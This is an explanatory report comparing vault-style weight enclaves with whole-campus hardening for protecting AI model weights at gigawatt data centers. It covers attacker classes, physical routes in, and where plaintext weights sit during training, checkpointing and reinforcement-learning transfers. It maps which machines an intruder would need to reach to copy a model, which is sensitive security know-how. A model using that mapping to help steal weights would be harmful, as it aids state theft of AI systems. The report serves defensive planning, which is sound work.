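# Isolated weight enclaves versus whole-campus hardening at gigawatt AI sites

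## What are the two designs, and what must they protect?

Companies train the most capable AI models in data centers with hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. Training produces a very large file of numbers, the model's weights, and anyone who copies that file can run the model. Security specialists now plan for foreign intelligence services that could physically enter the site as well as hack the network, so protecting a model partly depends on walls, guards and shielding.

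The developer then has to decide how much of the site should get state-level protection, meaning protection built to withstand a foreign state's best operatives. One design gives it only to a small area that contains the stored weights and the keys that unlock them, and leaves the chips in an ordinary commercial data center. The other gives it to every building that contains chips and to the grounds between them. The small area costs far less to guard, but guarding it also protects far less unless the weights can stay inside while the chips outside do the computing.

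### Weights, checkpoints and keys

A neural network turns an input into an output by multiplying it, layer after layer, by huge tables of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the output, which takes far more computation than running the finished model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US policy research organization RAND that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It put the cost of running a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or roughly 750 words. These prices are old, but weights are attractive to steal because running a model costs so much less than training one.

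A stolen weights file can be used outside its owner's building. According to RAND, the thief also needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, a talk on guarding data centers, notes that a thief can also remove the safety training that the developer added before release. Without that training, the stolen model is as capable as the original but less restrained.

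During training, developers periodically save a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights together with whatever else the run needs to resume after a failure. A late checkpoint is nearly as valuable to a thief as the finished model. Developers usually protect checkpoints with encryption, which scrambles the file so that only someone with the key can read it. Much of the problem then shifts from guarding terabytes of weights to guarding the key, a number short enough to copy onto a slip of paper, which needs equally careful protection.

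Encryption protects weights least while they are in use. The arithmetic runs on accelerators, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's TPUs, which each have their own high-bandwidth memory beside the computing circuits. Accelerators compute with plaintext (unencrypted) weights, so anyone who could read that memory during the computation would not need the decryption key.

A developer might want to protect more than the weights. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft from a cross-industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) also include research code, the data going into models and the models' outputs, and they want to prevent tampering and disruption as well as copying. A small guarded area protects most easily against a thief who wants only the weights, because the weights are a definite file that somebody can lock up.

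### Four places to draw the line

In its purest form, the small area is a storage vault that holds weights, checkpoints and keys, but none of the accelerators that train the model. RAND's benchmark for its highest security level comes close to this. Weights sit on a network with no outside connection, under rules that stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. However, RAND made an exception for production use, and accelerators must be able to read a model's weights while it is training or serving users.

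Whole-campus hardening is the opposite design. The developer assumes that weights may be in any accelerator on the site, so it controls entrances, vets and escorts staff, inspects equipment and shields every building that holds accelerators.

Most of the serious proposals fall between the two. A developer can build a compute enclave, a guarded area that contains the weights and every machine that computes with them, and leave the rest of the company's systems outside. Thiergart and colleagues propose a "Weight Enclave" of this kind, which would hold training and every other job that needs direct access to the weights. The more of the campus's accelerators the training run occupies, the closer the enclave must come to the size of the campus.

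The security boundary can also be drawn around the accelerator itself. The weights then stay encrypted in storage and in transit, and become readable only inside a tamper-protected chip package or enclosure. This builds on confidential computing, hardware that isolates data while a processor works on it and proves to a remote party what code is running. If this worked against a state with physical access, the building around the chip would matter much less. Current products fall short of that, and Thiergart and colleagues note that vendors' threat models exclude physical attacks.

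People use "enclave" for a locked store of weights, a guarded cluster of machines and a protected region inside a processor, which has caused some confusion. "The weights stay in an enclave" could refer to a room with no accelerators, a hall with a hundred thousand of them, or a few square centimeters of silicon. The terms "storage vault", "compute enclave" and "chip-level boundary" avoid this ambiguity. "Weight Enclave" with capitals means only the compute enclave of the SL5 draft.

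### How strong an attacker?

RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, and matched each with a security level, SL1 to SL5, that can withstand it. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND report on protecting research methods, reproduces both scales. The figures below are rough ceilings for a single operation.

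| Class | People | Time | Budget | Typical attacker | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 1, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker | SL2 |
| OC3 | 10 | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate; also a lone insider with real access | SL3 |
| OC4 | 100 | 1 year | $10 million | State-sponsored group or intelligence agency | SL4 |
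| OC5 | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | A top state's highest-priority operation | SL5 |

State-level physical protection is meant to counter the attacker in the last row, OC5, which Thiergart and colleagues adopt as their threat: about 1,000 people whose expertise is years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion. That budget understates the attacker's resources because it excludes the infrastructure and access the state has built up over decades, its legal cover, and its power to intercept communications. RAND therefore warned against judging security by the price of a break-in, since a state that already owns the tools pays only the small extra cost of using them again. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations, so a frontier model would have to be among a government's few top priorities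 to draw an OC5 attack. That seems a fair assumption for the kind of laboratory the SL5 draft is written for, one close to automating AI research.

RAND says an SL4 system can "likely thwart" most standard operations by leading states, but only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of their top-priority ones. In 2024, RAND judged that no organization could yet reach SL5. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop anybody, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. In May 2025, Thiergart guessed, without public figures to go on, that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. The SL5 draft is meant to make SL5 achievable by 2028 or 2029.

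### The physical ways in

RAND listed 38 routes to a model's weights. Many of them rely on software or stolen passwords, and a developer has to close those with either design. The choice between the designs mostly affects the routes that need a person, an object or an antenna near the machines.

The most straightforward attack is physical entry, which ranges from slipping past a door control to an armed break-in. RAND also included a military takeover, though its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state that wants to stay hidden. A state can also bribe or blackmail an employee who already has access, or get its own candidate hired. Both risks grow with the perimeter, since a larger guarded area has more doors and more people with a legitimate reason to use them.

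An attacker needs only a moment of access to implant a device. RAND's example is a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of the computer it plugs into. A supplier or shipper can also implant a device before the equipment arrives, and the guards will then let it in with the delivery. Hardware leaving the site is also a risk. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list the removal of devices and storage among the ways to get at a developer's secrets, and data centers routinely send out failed parts.

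The last route is stray emissions. Working electronics leak faint radio signals and disturb the power lines that feed them, and an attacker who records this leakage may be able to reconstruct some of the data. TEMPEST is the government code name for both the problem and the shielding that counters it. Experts disagree about how much this matters. Side-channel attacks, which include this one, drew some of the widest differences of opinion in RAND's 2024 interviews. When Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts on protecting research methods, some with backgrounds in commercial cybersecurity doubted that emission shielding and similar measures were worth the cost, while those from the intelligence world mostly considered them essential. The intelligence experts' view deserves some extra weight for OC5 attackers, because many of RAND's national-security interviewees said that the great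 majority of the top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public, although outsiders cannot check this claim.

Strong defenses against one route of theft do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, a bribed technician could still steal the weights from a campus with perfect fences.

### A reference case

This comparison assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters (individual weights) of 2 bytes each, so one copy of the weights takes up 4 terabytes. The campus that holds it draws 1 gigawatt and has about 5,500 racks of 72 accelerators, or 396,000 in total, and each accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory. These assumptions were chosen to keep the arithmetic simple and don't describe any developer's actual model.

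The hardware figures are based on a real product, NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72 rack. NVIDIA's specification lists 72 GPUs per rack with 288 gigabytes of memory each, or 20.7 terabytes per rack, and allots 40,000 GPUs to a 100-megawatt site. At that ratio, a one-gigawatt site would have 400,000 GPUs in 5,556 racks. As a second check, NVIDIA's *DSX Facilities Infrastructure Reference Design Overview* describes an example site in the 250-megawatt class with 1,536 racks. Four such sites would have 6,144 racks, about 12 percent more than the reference case.

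Both NVIDIA figures assume a design that coordinates the racks' power demand within a fixed supply. The company rates a Vera Rubin rack at up to 330 kilowatts, and at that maximum a gigawatt would feed only about 3,000 racks. A real campus could therefore have many fewer than 5,500 racks, and the argument would still hold.

The model's small size relative to the campus matters more. On capacity alone, 14 accelerators could hold all the weights, and a single rack could hold five copies. The campus has about 114 petabytes of accelerator memory, enough for about 28,500 copies. Training also needs memory for much else, so a run would keep fewer copies than this. To use stolen weights, a thief would need hardware closer in scale to one rack than to a whole campus.

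Gigawatt AI sites exist. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), a November 6 ranking by the research group Epoch AI, puts the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 in Memphis at 946 and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 824. Epoch's directory has since raised its figure for Colossus 2 to 1,246 megawatts. These figures count the power available to computing equipment and leave out cooling, which typically adds 20 to 40 percent. They are estimates, based largely on satellite images and permits, and Epoch expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

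Abilene is the closest match in hardware. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a running log, lists 302,400 NVIDIA B300 chips there on November 1, and the site's total computing power implies that it also has other chips.

New Carlisle better illustrates how much ground guards would have to cover. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) estimates its capital cost at $39.3 billion, about forty times the budget of the largest operation on RAND's scale. The site uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, so the rack count from the reference case would not apply. The trade outlet TelcoNews describes a site of 1,200 acres with 30 planned buildings, each of more than 200,000 square feet. Epoch AI found from satellite images that when the campus had reached 910 megawatts, buildings 17 and 18 were newly roofed and the ground for later ones was still bare. A gigawatt there therefore takes roughly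 18 buildings. NVIDIA's example site is more compact, with just under a million square feet on 157 acres for a quarter of a gigawatt. At that density, whole-campus hardening would still have to cover close to 4 million square feet for a full gigawatt.

### The question that decides between them

A vault of a few rooms is a much smaller space to secure than 4 million square feet, but its advantage depends on whether additional, less secure copies of the weights exist elsewhere. RAND's list includes such copies of sensitive data, and RAND observed that they let a thief take the weights however good the system's security is otherwise. An accelerator outside the vault with plaintext weights in its memory holds all or part of such a copy.

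The layout of a modern site makes this a practical concern. In NVIDIA's design, checkpoints pass between a central storage area and the GPU halls, and a fiber network joins all the halls so that they can work as a single cluster. The protection needed in the halls depends on whether plaintext weights, which a thief could use, must be present across the cluster during training. If not, the developer could guard the storage area and spend little on the halls. If so, it has to extend the guarded boundary to the accelerators by enclosing them, sealing the chips or hardening the campus.

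## Where do the weights sit during a training run?

Ordinary training puts plaintext weights in accelerator memory throughout the cluster. A large model does not fit on one accelerator, so developers divide its weights among many and run many copies of that arrangement in parallel to process the training data faster. An enclave that holds only the stored weight file leaves all of these working copies outside it. How much an intruder could take from any one machine depends on how the developer divides the model.

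### One training step

Training repeats the same step many thousands of times, and each step has four parts. In the forward pass, the accelerators run a batch of text through the model layer by layer and score its predictions. In the backward pass, they work through the layers in reverse and calculate a gradient for every weight, which measures how the error would change if that weight changed slightly. They then exchange gradients so every copy of the model learns from the whole batch. Finally, they update the weights using the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes.

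The weights normally stay in high-bandwidth memory throughout a training run. In a draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) list weights and gradients among the data that accelerators keep in fast memory during training. In the forward pass, the chip copies blocks of each weight matrix from that memory into its computing circuits and multiplies them by the data. The backward pass needs the same weights again, because the gradients in one layer depend on the weights of the layers after it. A developer who removed the weights from the chip after the forward pass would have to bring them back within the same training step.

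In the exchange, the accelerators send each other gradients. A full set of gradients is as large as the model, but a thief could do little with it without the weights from some earlier point in the run.

The update uses a second copy of the weights. 16-bit numbers are too coarse to register the tiny changes from one step, so the optimizer usually keeps a 32-bit "master" copy, adds the changes to it, and rounds the result to get the 16-bit working copy for the next step. A thief could use either copy. In many systems, each accelerator updates only its part of the master copy and then sends the new working weights to its peers, so weights also cross the network at the end of every step.

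Adam, the most common optimizer, also stores two running averages for each weight. This gives the usual estimate of 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the working weight, 2 for the gradient, 4 for the master weight and 8 for the two averages. For the reference model, that makes 32 terabytes of training state, eight times the size of the weights alone. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on its training software, gives a slightly higher figure of 18 bytes per parameter for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model, because it counts gradients at 4 bytes instead of 2. That comes to 810 gigabytes of weights, 1,620 of gradients and 4,860 of optimizer state.

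The weights alone would fit on 14 accelerators, but the full training state needs at least 112, or about a rack and a half. That count leaves no room for activations, the intermediate results that the forward pass saves for the backward pass, which can take up more memory than everything else combined. In NVIDIA's worked example for DeepSeek-V3, a model with 685 billion parameters, activations account for 131 of the 199.5 gigabytes that each GPU would need without memory-saving measures.

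### How developers divide a model

In data parallelism, each copy of the model, called a replica, works on a different part of the batch. The simplest version puts a full copy on every accelerator, but a 4-terabyte model does not fit on a 288-gigabyte chip. At this scale, a group of accelerators shares each copy, and the training run uses many such groups. All the replicas hold identical weights after every update.

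Tensor parallelism and pipeline parallelism are two of the three main ways developers split the model within a replica. Tensor parallelism cuts each weight matrix into slices. Every accelerator multiplies the data by its own slice, and the group combines the partial results. This takes constant communication, so developers usually keep the slices of one matrix within a server or a rack. Pipeline parallelism gives each accelerator a block of consecutive layers, and each block passes its output to the next.

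Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which replace parts of each layer with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 selects eight of 256 experts per token in each such layer, so each token uses only 37 billion of the model's 685 billion parameters. Different accelerators hold different experts, and each token's data travels to the accelerators that hold its selected experts. All the experts must stay in memory because any of them may be needed for the next token, so the design saves a great deal of computation without reducing the number of weights spread around the hall.

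Under all three splits, the accelerators pass data to each other while the weights stay in place. Fully sharded training moves the weights instead. Its best-known forms are ZeRO (the Zero Redundancy Optimizer) and FSDP (Fully Sharded Data Parallel). Each accelerator permanently stores only a small shard of the weights, gradients and optimizer state. Just before computing a layer, it collects the missing weight shards from its peers to assemble the complete layer, then deletes the assembled copy after use.

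| Method | What it divides | Weights one accelerator keeps | Weights that pass through it in a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The batch | A full copy | The full copy |
| Tensor parallelism | Each matrix | A slice of every matrix | The same slice |
| Pipeline parallelism | The stack of layers | A block of layers | The same block |
| Expert parallelism | The experts in each layer | Some experts and the weights that all tokens share | The same weights |
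| Full sharding | The storage of everything | A small shard | Everything it computes with, up to the whole model |

Milder forms of ZeRO do little for security because they shard only the optimizer state, so every replica still holds the working weights and their gradients in full. According to the Megatron Core report, each accelerator uses 6 + 12/*d* bytes of memory per parameter under this scheme, where *d* is the number of replicas that share the optimizer's work. With 390 replicas, the second term falls to about 0.03 bytes, but the 6 bytes for weights and gradients remain.

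### Permanent residence and exposure

If a developer fully sharded the reference model across all 396,000 accelerators, each accelerator would permanently store about 10 megabytes of weights. Based on that figure alone, the theft of one accelerator would hardly matter.

The figure leaves out the layers that each accelerator assembles. Suppose the model has 100 layers of 40 gigabytes each. NVIDIA's version of FSDP keeps two buffers, so that the next layer can arrive while the chip computes with the current one. The accelerator therefore holds up to 80 gigabytes of complete weights in its memory, which is 2 percent of the model and about 8,000 times its permanent share. During one step, all 4 terabytes move through it twice, once in the forward pass and once in the backward pass. An intruder who read the memory at a single instant would get at most two complete layers, but one who could run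 software on the chip for a whole step could copy the entire model, if there were somewhere to store it.

Developers are unlikely to shard a model this size across a whole campus, because the network would be too slow. At 50 gigabytes a second, the Megatron Core report's figure for links between servers, an accelerator would need 80 seconds to receive 4 terabytes in each of the forward and backward passes. Faster links would help, but developers have cheaper options. They can shard the model within small groups of accelerators and replicate it across groups (hybrid sharding), or they can combine sharding with expert parallelism, so that each accelerator gathers only the experts it is responsible for.

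Newer optimizers also limit how finely a developer can split the weights among accelerators. Muon, which many developers of recent models use instead of Adam for most of the weights, needs the gradient of a whole matrix at once. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a later DeepSeek model, therefore describes assigning complete matrices to each accelerator instead of slices, and capping the number of accelerators that share the non-expert weights. A 10-megabyte share could be smaller than one matrix. In Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the US company Arcee AI, one expert matrix of 3,072 by 3,072 weights is 19 megabytes.

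Tensor, pipeline and expert splits expose less of the model to each chip, although they store more on it. With 1,024 accelerators per replica and an even split, each accelerator would hold 3.9 gigabytes, or 0.1 percent of the model, and would never handle the rest. A thief would have to collect slices from about a thousand accelerators. Every replica holds the same weights, so a thief who missed a slice in one hall could look for it in another. Slices from different training steps would not match exactly, but late in a run, when the weights change slowly, the mismatch might matter little.

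### Published layouts

The clearest published example is K2, an open model with 65 billion parameters. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the developers trained it with 8-way tensor, 4-way pipeline and 15-way data parallelism, which takes 480 GPUs (8 × 4 × 15). The cluster held 15 complete copies of the 130-gigabyte model, each split across 32 GPUs in four servers, with about 4 gigabytes on each GPU.

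Arcee AI used hybrid sharding for Trinity Large. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster of 2,048 NVIDIA B300 GPUs, with sharding groups of 128 GPUs and expert groups of eight within a server. The cluster therefore holds 16 copies of the 800-gigabyte model, with about 6 gigabytes stored permanently on each GPU and about 50 gigabytes on each eight-GPU server. But a server's eight GPUs together handle all the experts, and in the usual arrangement each GPU gathers its eighth of them, along with the shared weights, during every step. All 800 gigabytes would then pass through each of the 256 servers.

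NVIDIA's example for DeepSeek-V3 splits one replica across 256 GPUs, with four pipeline stages and 64-way expert parallelism. An even split would put 5.4 gigabytes of weights on each GPU, but the actual figure is about 12, judging by the 36.4 gigabytes NVIDIA lists for weights and gradients together. The figure is higher because every GPU in a pipeline stage keeps its own copy of the weights that all tokens share. Real layouts often duplicate weights this way, even within one replica.

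*Piper* (2026), a paper on training software, supports the assumption of 1,024 accelerators per replica. It describes training a 1.7-trillion-parameter model on 1,024 GPUs. But the assumption is probably too high for the newest hardware. *WeightBridge* (Jiang, Hsia and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and Harvard University, describes training Kimi-K2, a Chinese model with about a trillion parameters, on 256 GPUs of 80 gigabytes each. Together those GPUs have 20.5 terabytes of memory, almost exactly as much as one Vera Rubin rack. A 2-trillion-parameter model might therefore train on two or three racks, if that were fast enough, and the campus would then hold around 2,000 replicas instead of 390.

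With larger GPU memories, developers can split a model across fewer chips. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on K2's successor, advises developers to consider dropping pipeline parallelism when GPU memory is sufficient and the batch is small, because training runs faster without it. With fewer splits, each chip holds a larger share of the model, so a thief has to reach fewer chips to steal all the weights.

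### What could an intruder reach?

With 1,024 accelerators per replica, the reference campus runs about 390 replicas, each filling a little more than 14 racks. The table below assumes that each replica occupies adjacent racks and that a row holds 16 racks, or 1,152 accelerators.

| Access to | Tensor, pipeline and expert splits | Full sharding, permanent share | Full sharding, over one step |
|---|---|---|---|
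| One accelerator | 3.9 GB (0.1%) | 10 MB | Up to the whole model |
| One rack | 281 GB (7%) | 0.7 GB | The whole model |
| One row | The whole model | 12 GB (0.3%) | The whole model |

These amounts apply to running machines. High-bandwidth memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, so a thief who unplugged and stole an accelerator would probably get no weights. An intruder has to read the memory in place, by running software on the machine or attaching equipment to it. Encrypting the accelerator's memory would make it harder to read with attached equipment.

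A partial copy of the weights is much less useful than its share of the bytes suggests. A model with a missing pipeline stage does not work, because every token has to go through every layer, although a thief missing only a few experts might have a degraded but usable model. Splitting the weights so that each accelerator holds only a small share would therefore give a developer real protection against an attacker who compromised a single machine.

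That protection is too limited to justify leaving the halls in an ordinary commercial building. Each of the campus's more than 300 rows holds the same complete set of weights, so a state needs to control only the least secure one. If the developer uses full sharding, controlling one rack is enough, and one server may be.

### Copies outside accelerator memory

Training software also makes heavy use of host memory, the ordinary memory attached to each server's main processor. The optimizer state and master weights are idle during the forward and backward passes, so the software can keep them in host memory until the next update. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, this frees 15 to 20 gigabytes on each GPU and adds 0.1 to 0.2 seconds to each step, according to the Megatron Core report. For most of each step, a complete 32-bit copy of the model is then in host memory, divided among the servers. Software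 running on the main processor, including the operating system, can normally read it without accessing the accelerator.

Checkpoints add more copies of the weights. Guo and Tomlinson describe data centers so dense that hardware fails daily and sometimes hourly. A single failed machine can stop a run that has been going for weeks, so developers save their progress often. For the reference model, a checkpoint takes 12 bytes per parameter, or 24 terabytes, because it can leave out the gradients and the 16-bit copy, which the software can recreate. The accelerators may have to wait while the software writes that much data to central storage.

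A developer can shorten the wait by writing each checkpoint first to solid-state drives inside the training servers and copying it to central storage afterwards. Unlike high-bandwidth memory, these drives keep their contents without power, so a technician who replaces a failed drive is holding part of a checkpoint. If the developer encrypts the drives and keeps the keys elsewhere, the technician can't read the data.

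In-memory checkpoints are faster still. Each server copies its part of the training state into its own host memory and into that of a neighboring server, which can supply the data if the first one fails. Divided over a replica of 1,024 accelerators, 24 terabytes of training state comes to a manageable 23 gigabytes per accelerator, or 94 gigabytes for a server with four of them, and twice that with the neighbor's copy. Encryption protects these checkpoints less than it protects a file in a vault, because the same machines need access to the key to recover quickly.

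A replacement machine can also fetch its weights directly from a healthy replica. Arcee AI kept spare servers for Trinity Large, which trained on new hardware with frequent early faults. A spare holds no weights until it replaces a failed machine and receives a share of them. Each failure therefore changes which machines hold weights, so the spares need the same protection as the machines they replace.

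### Reinforcement learning sends the weights out again and again

After the main training run, developers improve a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the trainer adjusts the weights to make good attempts more likely. Much of the work is generating text, which runs best on a different arrangement of hardware than training does. Some developers let the same accelerators alternate between the two jobs. Others use separate pools, so the trainer must send the new weights to the generating machines after each update or every few updates.

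Generating machines need no gradients or optimizer state, so a complete copy of the model fits on far fewer accelerators than training requires. Many developers also round the weights to 8 bits, which halves their size. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on open training software, describes a run with GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter model, on 64 NVIDIA GB300 GPUs. The trainer used 32 GPUs for a single replica. The other 32 formed eight groups of four, each a separate server with a complete 8-bit copy of the model. An intruder who reached any one of those eight servers would have found everything needed to run the model.

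Several teams have measured the transfers, mainly because the accelerators often stand idle while they take place:

| Source | Model | Sent to | Time per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *FlashNext-RL* (2026) | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, about 260 GB sent | 24 GPUs in 6 groups | 15 to 18 seconds |
| *fabric-lib* (2025) | Kimi-K2, 1 trillion parameters | 128 GPUs | 1.2 seconds |

Earlier systems took 10 to 100 seconds to transfer the weights of models the size of Kimi-K2, according to *fabric-lib*. Jiang and colleagues saw GPUs in one production system stall on weight transfers for up to 27 percent of total running time. Developers thus have a strong commercial reason to move weights around the cluster as fast as possible, and a security measure that slowed the transfers would be expensive.

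The route the weights take also affects how exposed they are to theft. In the *FlashNext-RL* system, the trainer gathers the shards of one layer at a time, converts them to the standard file layout for published models, and sends them out from a single GPU. After every step, nearly the whole model therefore passes through one GPU in the form a thief could use most easily. A 95-gibibyte lookup table never moves, because each generating group has its own copy. Sending the data would take only about 0.7 seconds per receiving server, and most of the 15 to 18 seconds is spent gathering, converting and loading. In the faster *fabric-lib* design, the model doesn't pass through a single GPU, because each of 256 training GPUs sends its part directly to the GPUs that need it. However, the training GPUs still rebuild each complete matrix from its shards before sending it.

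Transfers can also leave copies in host memory. Jiang and colleagues at Meta found that in one internal system, every generating server assembled the full model in its main processor's memory, and each of its GPUs then loaded the part it needed. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a design that avoids this by sending new weights directly from GPU to GPU, without passing them through host memory or storage. The generating machines still end up with full copies.

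The trainer can send much less data by transmitting only the weights that have changed. In *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), this reduced the data by a factor of 32 to 54, or about 100 with compression, and left the receivers with exactly the same weights as a full transfer. For the reference model, a factor of 100 would shrink an update from 4 terabytes to 40 gigabytes. An eavesdropper who intercepted one such update would have only fragments of the weights, but a thief who already had a full copy could keep it current by stealing 1 percent as much data each time. Smaller updates also make it practical to put the generating machines in another building or city, which would add a second site to protect.

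On the reference campus, the copies used for generation could far outnumber those used for training. Suppose the developer gives half the accelerators to each job and runs generation in groups of 16, each with 4.6 terabytes of memory for a 2-terabyte 8-bit copy and its working data. The generating half would hold about 12,400 copies, compared with about 190 in the training half. Each full update would send about 25 petabytes of weights to the generating half.

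The generating machines are also harder to isolate. Jiang and colleagues note that when a model learns to write software, browse the web or operate a computer, each attempt spends much of its time waiting for sandboxes (isolated environments where the model's code can run safely) and external services. The machines with the most compact copies of the model therefore constantly exchange data with the software that the developer trusts least. They need at least as much protection as the trainers, and a compute enclave around only the training cluster would leave out most of the complete copies.

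## Can accelerators train a model without holding its weights?

No known method lets a large cluster train a frontier model without plaintext weights in its accelerators. Some systems store the weights elsewhere and deliver them only when a chip needs them. Others compute on encrypted weights, which works for small models but requires much more computation. Still others divide the model so that no participant has a complete working copy.

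### Storing the weights apart from the accelerators

Keeping weights on separate machines is an older practice than large language models. Google's DistBelief system, which Dean and colleagues described in 2012, stored the current weights on a group of machines called a parameter server. Worker machines fetched a copy, calculated gradients from their share of the data and sent the gradients to the server, which updated the weights. The master copy stayed on the parameter server, but each group of workers still had a complete plaintext copy. Developers later switched to direct exchange between accelerators because the central servers became a bottleneck.

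Offloading can move the weights, as well as the optimizer state, into larger and cheaper memory. The best-known system is Microsoft's ZeRO-Infinity, which builds on ZeRO sharding. According to *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), it can keep tens of terabytes of training state in host memory or on solid-state drives, which would be enough for the reference model's 32 terabytes. The software moves the data through a few tens of gigabytes of reserved host memory, which it constantly reuses. According to the survey *Training and Serving System of Foundation Models* (2024), the accelerators still do the forward and backward passes, so each layer's weights must reach them in plaintext. Since the host memory and drives are usually in the same servers as the accelerators, offloading does not move the weights into a vault. It can even make theft easier, because a stolen drive still holds its data.

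Cerebras, a US company that builds chips the size of a whole silicon wafer, sells a system that comes closer to keeping the weights in a separate store. In its "weight streaming" mode, an external storage unit called MemoryX holds all the weights, gradients and optimizer state. At each training step, MemoryX sends out the weights one layer at a time, and a network called SwarmX delivers a copy to every wafer-scale computer. Each computer applies the layer to its own part of the batch before the next layer replaces it. In the backward pass, the computers calculate gradients, SwarmX adds them together, and MemoryX uses the total to update the weights. *Jais 2* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centric models, describes training on two clusters of 64 such computers, and *Benchmarking the Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a similar flow of weights.

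Weight streaming greatly reduces what stays on the compute side. The master weights, optimizer state and checkpoints can all remain in the storage unit, and a broken computer sent for repair takes almost nothing with it. But at every training step, every computer receives every layer in a form it can compute with. An intruder who could read the layers as they arrived at any one of the 64 computers would have the whole model after a single step. During training, the design therefore exposes more of the model per machine than a GPU cluster with tensor and pipeline splits, where each accelerator handles only its own slice.

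The published training runs are also far smaller than those a gigawatt campus would host. *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) mentions tests with models of more than 175 billion parameters, and *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports that speed rises in proportion to the number of computers, up to 64 per job. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the current generation of Cerebras hardware supports up to 1.2 petabytes of external memory, enough for a model of 24 trillion parameters. The chip has only 44 gigabytes, so a 40-gigabyte layer of the reference model would leave hardly any room for activations, and the storage unit would have to send each layer in pieces. OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity to run models, not train them.

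### How much data would leave the vault?

Suppose a developer applied weight streaming to the reference campus, with the storage unit inside a vault and the accelerators outside. If a training step takes 20 seconds and the vault sends all 4 terabytes once per step, the link has to carry 200 gigabytes, or 1.6 terabits, a second. That assumes a network outside the vault copies one transmission to all 390 replicas. The accelerators need the weights again in the backward pass, so if they discard each layer after use, the vault has to send all the weights twice per step.

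| What crosses the vault wall | Direction | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| One broadcast per step | Out | 200 GB/s |
| One broadcast for each of the two passes | Out | 400 GB/s |
| A separate transmission to each of 390 replicas, once per step | Out | 78 TB/s |
| Gradients, added together outside the vault | In | 200 GB/s |

Two fiber links of 800 gigabits a second could carry the single broadcast, so the design is technically feasible. But links that fast remove one of the vault's best defenses, a narrow exit. A vault that only stores files could limit its exit to 1 megabit a second, and the model's 4 terabytes would then take about a year to leave. The two broadcast links together are 1.6 million times as fast and send out a complete copy of the model every 20 seconds. If an alarm cut the links one minute after an intruder began recording, the intruder would already have three complete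 copies.

Monitoring the link for weights wouldn't help either, since its normal traffic consists of weights. Larger batches would lengthen the steps, but even at one step per minute, the vault would send out the whole model every minute. The developer could cut the traffic much further by sending only the weights that had changed, but the accelerators would then have to keep the rest between steps, so the halls would again contain a full working copy.

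Encrypting the stream protects it from someone who taps the cable, but the accelerators at the other end need the key. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) proposes decrypting the weights as late as possible on small devices that run finished models. A circuit between the main memory and the accelerator would decrypt the weights 64 bytes at a time as they enter the accelerator's on-chip memory. Nobody has manufactured the circuit yet, but Naskar projects that the design would preserve 98.4 percent of the memory's full speed, based on a model of the circuit and measurements of existing chips.

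With this design, plaintext weights exist only briefly and only inside the chip. The developer has to trust the chip, and Naskar's threat model leaves out attackers who open it or measure its emissions. Training would also require changing the encryption to use a fresh number for every update. The scrambling pattern depends on the key, the memory address and a number chosen for each model, so the pattern would repeat if the optimizer wrote new weights to the same address. Anyone who had recorded both encrypted versions could then work out how the old and new weights differed.

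### Computing on weights that stay encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The result is also encrypted, and only the key holder can read it. In principle, a vault could keep the key and send encrypted weights to the halls, so the accelerators would never hold anything a thief could use.

CKKS, the encryption scheme that most neural-network researchers use, packs thousands of numbers into each ciphertext (encrypted block). It supports only addition, multiplication and shifting numbers between positions, so programmers have to approximate every other function in the model with polynomials. Each multiplication also uses up some of the ciphertext's limited capacity for further calculation, and a computationally intensive operation called bootstrapping has to restore it.

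The fastest recent systems hide the user's prompt from the company that runs the model, but the company's server computes with plaintext weights. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, in 94.5 seconds on one NVIDIA H100 GPU and 25.3 seconds on eight. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had needed 366.4 seconds on one. Fan and colleagues say explicitly that they do not protect the weights.

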